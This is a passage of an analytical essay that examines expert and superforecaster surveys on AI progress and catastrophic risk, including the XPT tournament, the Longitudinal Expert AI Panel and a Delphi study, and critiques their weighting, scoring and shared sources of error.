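Unlikely things do happen, and the same advances in language models lie behind all four of these results, so the results are not four separate surprises. Still, both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, so their eightfold disagreement about extinction did not guarantee that their errors were independent.

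Superforecasters and domain experts also both misjudged progress in climate technology, this time by expecting too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million.

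In all six cases the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI because it was moving quickly.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Well-educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving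 quantities or rare events that didn't occur, which favours such rules.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the median ahead of roughly five in six individuals. Participants' errors must therefore have differed enough for many to cancel out. But the median did no better than extending the trend, and pooling could not remove the error that both groups made about AI.

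### Why accuracy does not settle whom to trust

The institute wanted to know whether people who forecast well in the short run see more or less danger in the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

If an organiser used these scores to weight the two groups' median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 (0.38% and 3%), the medians would get about equal weight, because the groups were about equally accurate. The mean would be 1.7% and the geometric mean of odds 1.1%, and neither group's median supports either figure. Weighting individuals by accuracy instead would not help much, because accurate forecasters held the same range of views on extinction as inaccurate ones.

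This doesn't mean that both groups are equally likely to be right about extinction. People who make the same forecasts get the same score, even if they disagree about everything else, and the two groups' short-run forecasts may have been too similar for their scores to differ. A passage from the tournament report, quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least concerned about AI.

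The AI specialists were less wrong about AI, which is a reasonable ground for trusting them and ignoring the climate questions. But the four AI questions measured how fast AI's abilities would grow. The 22 participants in the later project mostly agreed that AI would become very powerful this century. They disagreed about what would happen then, and benchmark scores can't settle that. Reciprocal scores favour the people with the lowest estimates. An organiser's choice of measure would therefore largely determine the resulting risk estimate.

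More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, although only five domain experts answered. According to McCluskey, if Bostrom says nothing clear, a panel of experts will guess what he would say. The question would then be resolved intersubjectively, by the panel's opinion instead of an outside fact. A yes would favour the domain experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. Either result would be evidence about when AGI arrives, but the two groups' extinction forecasts differed sixfold even when they assumed that it had arrived.

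## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Months of debate in the XPT changed few minds and wore some participants out. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025, it dropped the teams and the discussion. Members get five or six questions roughly once a month, answer them alone and explain their answers in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the design and the results of the first three surveys, called waves. The institute plans to run new waves for at least three years.

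### How the panel works

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey. They included 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, nearly three times as long as AI Impacts' respondents. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

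Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute adds prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. Its scoring rules give forecasters the best expected score if they report what they believe. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers can undermine this incentive by rewarding more extreme forecasts.

Whether members can see one another's answers before forecasting depends on whether the question is new. For a new question, the institute shows background information, past data and the rules for settling the question, then asks for a forecast. Murphy and colleagues don't say that other members' answers stay hidden, but their description of the survey mentions neither a display of those answers nor a chance to discuss the questions, so in practice the elicitation is blind.

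The institute then publishes the results, and members can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. It plans to repeat some questions each year, and by then members may have read the group's earlier answers and the reasons for them. A repeated question is therefore somewhat like a slow Delphi round, except that members don't have to read the summary.

Because members don't discuss the questions, nobody corrects a misreading before the answers are submitted. The institute had to exclude a question about AI in schools from its analysis because forecasters had understood it in opposite ways.

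Members also see the same background figures, which Murphy and colleagues admit reduces independence. One figure was soon out of date. When the institute asked what share of US work hours would involve generative AI, it gave the current share as 2%, from an early draft of a study. A later draft gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, nine times the figure they were shown. The same ninefold growth from 4.1% would give 37%. Members may not have reasoned this way, but if the low figure had any effect, it probably lowered most of their forecasts together.

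Some forecasts stay very close to the current figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in Wave 4, members forecast the share of hires at 15 leading technology companies with a year's experience or less. The share was 7% at the time, down from 15% in 2023, and the median expert forecast 7.8% for 2040.

Wave 10, in June and July 2026, covered AI's possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected Americans to live ten years longer in 2100 if AI progress was rapid than if it was slow. But most groups' median forecasts put the world's average life satisfaction in 2040 at about 5.5 or 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, up only slightly from 5.44, however fast AI progressed.

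Such forecasts may be anchored on the current figure. They may also be sensible, since a rule that predicted no change beat most individuals in the XPT. Members also bring in their own anchors. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) notes that many forecasters relied on institutions' projections to estimate AI's future electricity use.

### Who joined

The institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and think-tank researchers. Its full list of candidates included about 4,000 people, and 280 of them (7%) completed a survey. Others joined after an invitee recommended them.

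Recommendations can fill a panel with like-minded friends, so the institute asked each person to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This produced 172 more invitations. The institute also set minimum qualifications, but these excluded only seven of the recommended people who enrolled.

Respondents differed from the invitees as a whole. Murphy and colleagues found ties to effective altruism among 28% of respondents and 14% of invitees. Their definition was deliberately broad and included anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had funding ties to the movement. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of invitees.

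To correct for this, the institute weights the answers so that the respondents match the original invitees in age, gender, education, ties to effective altruism and several other characteristics. It also gives each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight. In Wave 1, the weights reduced the share with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12%. Weighting barely changed the results, with a median change across the experts' forecasts of zero in each of the first three waves. The largest single change was 0.38 standard deviations.

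This is good evidence that the extra effective altruists did not skew the headline figures, but it isn't evidence that the figures are right, because both groups could be wrong. For example, experts with ties to effective altruism might forecast an average AI score of 18% on some test, and the other experts 12%, when the actual score turns out to be 33%.

| Weight on experts with ties | Average forecast | Error, in percentage points |
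|---|---|---|
| 28% | 13.7% | −19.3 |
| 14% | 12.8% | −20.2 |
| 0% | 12.0% | −21.0 |

Weighting can only move the average between 12% and 18%, because it doesn't change anyone's answer. Both groups are at least 15 points too low, so at least that much error remains whatever the weights. If both groups had said 12%, the panel would have been 21 points too low under any weighting.

The weights also can't correct for differences that the institute didn't measure. An economist who answers stands in for economists of similar age and experience who declined, but those who declined may think differently about AI. This is a serious limitation because 93% of the candidates did not take part.

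The groups on the panel give similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, such as economists and computer scientists, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Superforecasters and experts did not differ significantly on 69% of forecasts.

Agreement across the four professions is weaker confirmation than it may look, because all four groups had the same background figures and were small enough that real differences between them could go undetected.

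### Disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each

Individual members disagree much more than the groups do. On many questions, each expert gives a 25%, 50% and 75% quantile. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each expert's three answers, pool the curves and split the variance of the result into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

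The average of the experts' own variances measures how unsure experts are individually, and the variance of their means measures how much they disagree with one another. Across all questions of this type, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variance and disagreement between experts for 51%.

The 51% is not evidence that the experts think independently. Suppose engineer A's forecast for a tunnel centres on 2026 and engineer B's on 2034, each with a standard deviation of four years. Each engineer's own variance is 16. Their means are each four years from the overall average of 2030, so the variance between them is also 16, and the split is 50–50.

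If the tunnel opens in 2030, A is four years early, B is four years late, and their errors cancel. If it opens in 2045, A is 19 years early, B is 11 years early, and their average is 15 years early. The split is 50–50 in both cases because the calculation doesn't use the opening date. Making every forecast ten years earlier would also leave both parts of the variance unchanged.

Experts would disagree less if they copied each other, but also if they had all read the same good evidence. Some of their disagreement also comes from interpreting questions differently. In Wave 2, the institute asked whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. Experts who gave high probabilities tended to count any useful collaboration between people and AI, while those who gave low ones tended to read the phrase more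 strictly. Such differences in interpretation add to the 51% even if the experts agree about what AI will be able to do.

The split is still a good reason not to look only at the spread of the experts' central estimates. The middle half of those estimates for the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030 ran from 9% to 30%. The middle half of the pooled forecast, which includes each expert's own uncertainty, ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

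### When the panel settles the question

The institute settles most LEAP questions with outside data, but it will settle some by asking the panel. This method, called intersubjective resolution, caused the main dispute over LEAP's results.

In Wave 1, the institute described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In "slow progress", AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In "rapid progress", AI can write a prize-worthy novel, and no freelance software engineer can outperform it. "Moderate progress" falls between the two. Members forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality in December 2030. The experts' average forecasts were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid.

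The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that even the slow scenario was extremely aggressive. Panelists who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched their view, and calling large advances "slow" could have anchored panelists, making still larger advances seem ordinary. Nobody has tested whether the label had this effect, though the institute could do so by giving a random half of the panel a more modest slow scenario.

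The objection has weakened since then, at least for software. By May 2026 the best AI model could complete tasks that take a human expert about three hours, succeeding 80% of the time. Predicting that AI will complete half of the eight-hour tasks by the end of 2030 no longer looks bold.

The same post pointed out that the institute had reported the forecasts of a vote as probabilities. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that rapid progress would be the closest match. But suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 80% of the panel to choose it. If it doesn't, the expert still expects 15% to choose it, because people will interpret events differently. The expert's forecast for the vote should then be:

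0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%

This is more than twice the probability that the expert gives to the scenario. The two figures are certain to match only if the expert expects the whole panel to vote correctly. After readers raised the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute revised both the report and the forum post announcing it.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a related complaint about Wave 5. It argues that the institute's blog post left out the full report's nuance about when AI would overtake superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

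Intersubjective resolution, in which the panel's own vote settles a question, treats a shared error as the right answer if the error lasts until the vote. Better reporting can't fix this. If outside data settled the question, the same error would lower everyone's score. Reciprocal scoring has a similar problem because it rewards forecasters for matching another group's mistakes. The members who vote in 2030 will have seen five more years of AI progress, which should remove some errors, but they may still share assumptions about what counts as rapid.

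LEAP also uses a panel vote to determine when AGI has arrived. In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which they would agree if they did. It defined AGI as commercially available AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

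| Group | Chance that the panel agrees before 2100 | Median year if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 2047 |

The institute summarises the experts' answer as AGI by 2050, but that date assumes that the panel will agree at some point this century. An expert who gave the median answers would see an 80% chance of agreement this century and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The median answer for 2065, on the same assumption, was 75%, which makes the overall chance 60%. If the probability rises steadily between those years, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

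AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date, 2047, for a harder target that included physical work. LEAP's members may be more cautious, or they may expect the panel to take some years to agree that AGI has arrived.

### What changed in nine months

In Wave 8 the institute also repeated a question from Wave 1 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Members divided their probability across a scale from 5 to 10. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The table gives averages for members who answered in both waves.

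| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Although the averages shifted only slightly, 15% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one.

Members could have read the Wave 1 results, which the institute published in November 2025, before answering again. Superforecasters closed about half of the gap between their average and the experts', which could be a sign of herding. But the experts' average was already the highest and rose further, whereas moving towards another group's average would have lowered it.

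Other evidence is harder to interpret. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely answer rose from 38% to 53% over nine months, after the institute had reported it as the median expert's answer. AI news during that period could explain the rise, but so could the influence of the published result. The institute could distinguish between these explanations by asking similar experts who had never seen the results, or by withholding the results for some questions until members had answered them twice.

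### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered catastrophes in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. This threshold is far higher than the million deaths that count as catastrophic in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe of this size.

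| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress was rapid, but about 30% if it was slow. Members wrote that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Having to consider both scenarios may also have encouraged them to give clearly different numbers, since giving the same number twice would suggest that the speed of progress doesn't matter.

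Combining the figures in the table into a single estimate would require a probability for each scenario. The 28% and 23% from Wave 1 can't serve as those probabilities because they are forecasts of a vote. Moderate progress would also need its own estimate. Readers can reasonably say only that a single figure for 2100 would probably lie between 2% and 10%.

That range is close to the gap between superforecasters (2.13%) and AI specialists (12%) in the XPT, but different expectations about the speed of progress explained only part of the gap.

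Members gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

LEAP's long-range estimates can't be checked for decades, but AI has already caught up with some of its forecasts.

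| What members forecast | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on a set of hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially assists in solving a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

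The programming forecast from Wave 4 looks like the worst miss, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score that the median expert expected five years later. But a reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the advance was smaller than it appears from the scores. The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 14% means about two correct answers and 33% means five. Earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one, so AI as a whole had gone from three solved problems to five.

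METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task AI could complete with 80% success was 1.5 hours long. Less than three weeks later, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and only 18 minutes below the experts'. Members could answer until 11 May, so a few may have known the result.

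The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Its proof does not discredit the 60% forecast for 2040, which correctly put the odds above 50%. The 10% forecast for 2027 will have a squared error of 0.81 if the institute resolves that question as a yes, compared with 0.16 for the 2040 forecast.

A proof alone may not resolve the 2027 question as a yes. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, must credibly report that a solution exists. Unless AI found the solution alone, most members of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably could not have been made without AI. Many experts who gave low probabilities pointed out that the prize can't be awarded until two years after publication, so some of their caution was about procedure rather than mathematics.

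Procedure is unlikely to explain all of it. Some experts doubted that current AI systems could produce the new ideas such a proof would need. About nine in ten experts gave a probability below 45% for 2027. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so almost everyone was surprised in the same direction.

Even the optimists had little independent evidence. They most often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems. That problem later turned out to concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, not the Riemann hypothesis.

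All three cases suggest that LEAP's members underestimate how fast AI's abilities grow, as both groups did in the XPT. But these cases are a biased sample, because AI can overtake a low forecast years before its deadline, while nobody can show that a high forecast was wrong until the deadline arrives. For example, the median expert expects driverless vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and if that is far too high, nobody can be sure for years. The three cases also share a cause, which is AI's rapid improvement at mathematics and programming.

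A fair test would score every question that has reached its deadline, including those with unsurprising answers. LEAP suits this because members must answer all or almost all of the questions, whereas many XPT participants skipped some. With enough outcomes, the institute could calculate the error correlation between each pair of members, and from that the effective number of experts on the panel for short-range questions. Murphy and colleagues expect much more precise accuracy results as questions resolve in 2027 and 2030.

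## A Delphi study of AI risks with 272 experts

Unlike LEAP's members, the experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues could revise their answers after seeing the group's. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the forecasts cover the five years to late 2030.

### Three rounds and two scenarios

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels of harm twice, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because a figure such as a share of GDP might have anchored the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have pictured quite different policies.

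After a blind first round, experts saw histograms of the group's ratings, the anonymous comments, and an AI-written summary of those comments. The main paper describes feedback in both later rounds, but the supplement's example of severity feedback comes only from Round 3, so experts may have had only one chance to compare their severity estimates with the group's.

The AI-written summaries gave all the experts a new shared source. The published example, on AI that pursues its own goals, accompanies twelve comments, although 125 experts had claimed expertise in that risk. It opens with predictions of substantial to severe harm and mentions the sceptics only near the end. Experts could also read the original comments, but those short of time may have read only the summary, and a slant in it would have pushed them all in the same direction.

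The questionnaire was also pre-filled with each expert's previous answers, so keeping an answer took no effort. This probably limited drift towards the group's average, but it means an unchanged answer could reflect a lack of time as easily as conviction.

### What the panel expected

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, along with the panel's mean probability that each would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, and "competitive dynamics" means racing to release AI before it is safe.

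| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

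The 18 risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two rows. If 18 unrelated catastrophes each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If experts were mostly describing the same few disasters under different headings, that chance could be little more than the 21.5% for the highest single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts for this overall probability and warn against inferring it.

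They also describe 10% as a reference level, not an objective threshold, and say that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. The interval for false information already includes 10%. The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits this caution and says that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, as if the panel's average opinion were a measured property of the risks.

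Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The two frameworks they cite come from US agencies responsible for dams, and engineers can study past dam failures. The argument is reasonable if the 10% is roughly right, but the frameworks aren't evidence that it is.

### Who rated which risks

The researchers recruited people through direct invitations, referrals, a public self-nomination form and targeted outreach. They invited 826 people through the first two channels, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The remaining experts, about 109 of the 272 (40%), came through the other two channels, for which there is no response rate.

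Nearly all the experts qualified by having worked on AI risk for at least two years. People who think the risks are negligible seldom choose that work, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that those who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned. Only nine experts said they worked at a frontier AI company. Unlike LEAP, the Delphi study reports no attempt to seek out people who disagreed or to weight the answers, though it suggests reweighting for future work.

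Experts decided for themselves which risks they were qualified to rate. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, while 163 claimed expertise in the lack of transparency in AI systems. Rating only familiar risks should reduce careless answers, but people who have built a career around a danger may overrate it. Since specialists rated every risk, this bias could raise all 24 estimates without changing their order much.

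The 24 groups of raters also overlapped heavily. Based on the published counts, the average expert claimed expertise in more than eight risks. A generally pessimistic person could therefore raise the estimates for eight risks at once. Such people probably exist, since XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease.

In one question, all 272 experts, whatever their field, could name up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. Concern and severity are different, so this gap doesn't measure specialists' bias. To test for bias, it would have been better to ask randomly selected experts to rate the severity of risks outside their own fields.

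### What changed between rounds

The paper and its supplements don't report how far the severity estimates moved between rounds or how much their spread shrank. *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, shows only Round 3, so readers can't tell whether the 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities rose or fell after experts saw the group's answers.

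Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues don't say whether the 58 others differed from those who stayed. If sceptics found the exercise pointless and left, the final average would rise without anyone changing their mind. The published numbers of raters for each risk don't show who left, because they match the numbers who claimed expertise among all 272.

The published comments show that some experts changed their answers after reading others' reasons. One raised their rating of education's vulnerability from "minimally" to "highly" after agreeing with comments about risks from interacting AI systems. Others kept disagreeing with the majority. One compared the majority's view that governments are responsible for preventing AI-enabled fraud to blaming judges for crime. But the researchers selected these comments for their clarity and variety, so counting them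 wouldn't show how common each reaction was.

The study's data are public. If they include each round, other researchers could compare the blind answers with the final ones and check whether the people who dropped out had given lower estimates.

### What the 95% intervals cover

Saeri and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new panel at random from the experts who answered, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and averages that panel's estimates. It repeats this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the averages. The interval shows how much the result might have changed if different experts of the same kind had happened to take part.

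The interval also gives a rough idea of how much the experts disagreed. For dangerous capabilities, it extends about 4.75 points either side of the mean, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in that risk answered, the standard deviation of their individual estimates was about 27 points, more than the mean. The spread would be roughly the same if a fifth of them said 75% and the rest said 8%, which would give a mean of 21.4% but a median of only 8%. The real answers were surely more varied, but the example shows how a worried minority could account for most of the mean.

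The intervals don't account for errors that the experts share. Suppose the severity scale led every expert to give twice the probability they otherwise would have. Without that error, the estimate for dangerous capabilities would be about 10.8%, with an interval from 8.5% to 13.2%. That interval doesn't overlap with the published one, and the bootstrap would not reveal the error.

According to the formula for correlated errors, a panel of 120 experts with an error correlation of 0.1, the low end of the usual range for human crowds, is equivalent to about nine independent experts. The interval would then run from about 4% to 39%, and that still assumes the panel has no overall bias. The true correlation is unknown, so this isn't a corrected interval, but the published one is probably much too narrow as a guide to the risk itself.

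### What experts counted as a catastrophe

The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democracy. Both a "total surveillance state" and the loss of a million lives count as catastrophic. The question, as MIT FutureTech gives it, is how likely each level of harm is over five years. This wording doesn't require the harm to come from a single event.

Some experts took this to mean that losses could be added up over several years. In several comments in the supplement, they put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year ($100 billion divided by five) and say that cyberattacks or AI-enabled scams have already passed it. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five more years at that rate would exceed $100 billion even if AI made no further progress. For someone who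 counts this way, the main uncertainty is how much of the crime to attribute to AI.

Another expert objected that the scale counts losses but ignores benefits. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, which is a catastrophe by the study's definition. The expert pointed out that this could happen in a future where most people are flourishing.

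The scale also has a gap. After testing the questionnaire on six experts, the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold for financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion. An expert who expected losses of $50 billion had no correct level to choose.

### Comparing the study with LEAP

In LEAP's closest forecast, the median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035, and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031, apparently on the same assumption. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives roughly 15% by 2031. This is approximate because the product of two medians may differ from the median expert's own answer.

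| | Delphi study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths required | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Financial threshold | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Intangible harms | Included | Not included |
| What counts | Harm from one type of risk over five years | One AI-driven event |
| Assumption about policy | No new AI-specific safeguards | None |
| Average reported | Mean | Median |
| Result | 21.5% by late 2030, for dangerous capabilities | Roughly 15% by 2031 |

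The two answers can be consistent, though the Delphi panel's looks far more pessimistic. The panel gave a higher probability to a catastrophe with a death threshold 20,000 times as high, and it did so for just one of 24 risks. An expert could give both answers by expecting AI-enabled crime to cause $100 billion in total losses by 2030 without any single event causing that much damage or killing 50 people.

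Most of the other differences could also raise the Delphi figure. Counting intangible harms adds ways to reach the top level, and assuming no new safeguards makes each one more likely. Using a mean instead of a median probably raises the figure too. The Delphi panel consists of specialists in AI risk, while LEAP also includes economists and people from the AI industry. The main difference that could instead raise the LEAP figure is its threshold of only 50 deaths.

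The format of the questions may matter too. LEAP participants estimate the probability of one event, while participants in the Delphi study divided points among five levels. Someone with no idea what to expect might put about 20 points on each level, close to the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. That may be a coincidence, since the panel's average answers were not evenly spread. One panelist raised a similar concern about the two scenarios, and wondered whether a drop of 5 or 10 points for mitigations reflected a preference for round numbers.

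So the two results neither support nor contradict each other. Saeri and colleagues say their estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, citing a question about an AI disaster that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion. This is a weak test, because an estimate of 10% is within an order of magnitude of anything from 1% to 100%. The organisers could find out whether the two panels disagree by giving a random half of each panel the other panel's question.

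### Breaking a risk into steps

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, break a risk into parts that specialists can estimate separately, instead of asking for the overall chance of a catastrophe. For cyber misuse, these parts might include the number of attackers, how often attacks succeed and how much damage each success does. The method uses IDEA, so specialists give their first answers privately and their final answers normally get equal weight.

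This makes it clearer what an estimate refers to and lets researchers check some parts, such as the cost of a typical attack, against records. But shared errors can multiply. If the experts overestimate each of those three quantities by 50%, their estimate of total damage will be more than three times the true figure.

The two projects may have consulted some of the same people. Murray is also among the Delphi study's 188 listed authors, many of whom served on its panel.

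## Shared sources behind AI forecasts

Two panels with no members in common can still repeat the same opinions if everyone on them has learned from the same few people, websites or AI systems. A better questionnaire can't remove this influence, because it affects the experts before they see the questions.

### Whose dates people repeat

A 2022 forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suggested that few of the people who state a date for advanced AI have worked it out themselves. Someone who hears fifty similar dates may count them as fifty independent opinions, even if they all come from the same ten or so people. The post warned that this would make people overconfident, and that groups that mostly talk among themselves could settle on a date without good reason.

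*Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey of 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk. Respondents named the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines, and could name themselves if they relied on their own judgment.

The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy and had written Bio Anchors, a report that predicts AI's arrival from estimates of the brain's computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all prominent writers on AI risk, came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving extra points for first choices barely changed the results.

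The listed sources are less varied than they appear. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky with Bio Anchors because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. Commenters under the earlier post argued that Bio Anchors overestimates the computing power AI needs by orders of magnitude. If the commenters are right, people who relied on the report gave dates that were too late, even if they chose their sources carefully.

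As an invented example, suppose a community gives 30% of its trust to one source, 10% to each of four others and 1% to each of 30 more. If all 35 sources are equally accurate and independent, and their followers add nothing of their own, the community's average is worth 7.5 independent experts, however many people belong to it. If the 30 smallest sources are repeating the largest, the average is worth 2.5. One commenter on the survey suspected hidden deference of this kind.

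The survey is weak evidence about how common deference is. Anyone could respond, and people with their own views may have been more likely to do so, while people without them may have been reluctant to admit it. Respondents ranked their sources but didn't say how much weight they gave each one, and they had to decide for themselves how much thought makes a borrowed view independent. The post advertising the survey gave three sample statements about deference, two of which relied on Cotra's work, and this may have led more respondents to name her. The answers of 91 forum users in 2022 are also a poor guide to how much the economists and computer scientists on panels such as LEAP defer today.

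### Copying or common news

Forecasters whose predictions shift together may be copying someone or reacting to the same event. After ChatGPT appeared, respondents to AI Impacts' survey moved their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years earlier, and nobody can say how much of the change came from the technology and how much from what famous people said about it.

The direction of the changes is a clue. Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and a well-known group then publishes a report with an estimate of 2036.

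| Forecaster | Before | Halfway towards the report's date | After news that brings every date forward three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2033 | 2027 |
| B | 2040 | 2038 | 2037 |
| C | 2050 | 2043 | 2047 |

People who copy the report move their dates towards 2036, so A's date, which was earlier than that, gets later. News of faster progress moves everyone's date earlier, including A's. The test isn't perfect, because people may also have good reason to move towards the report's date if it contains good new evidence. It also requires each forecaster's dates from shortly before and shortly after the report, which surveys taken a year or more apart can't supply.

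Forecasters can reasonably respond to the same news, but their errors become more alike if that news is misleading, as when a benchmark result exaggerates what an AI system can do.

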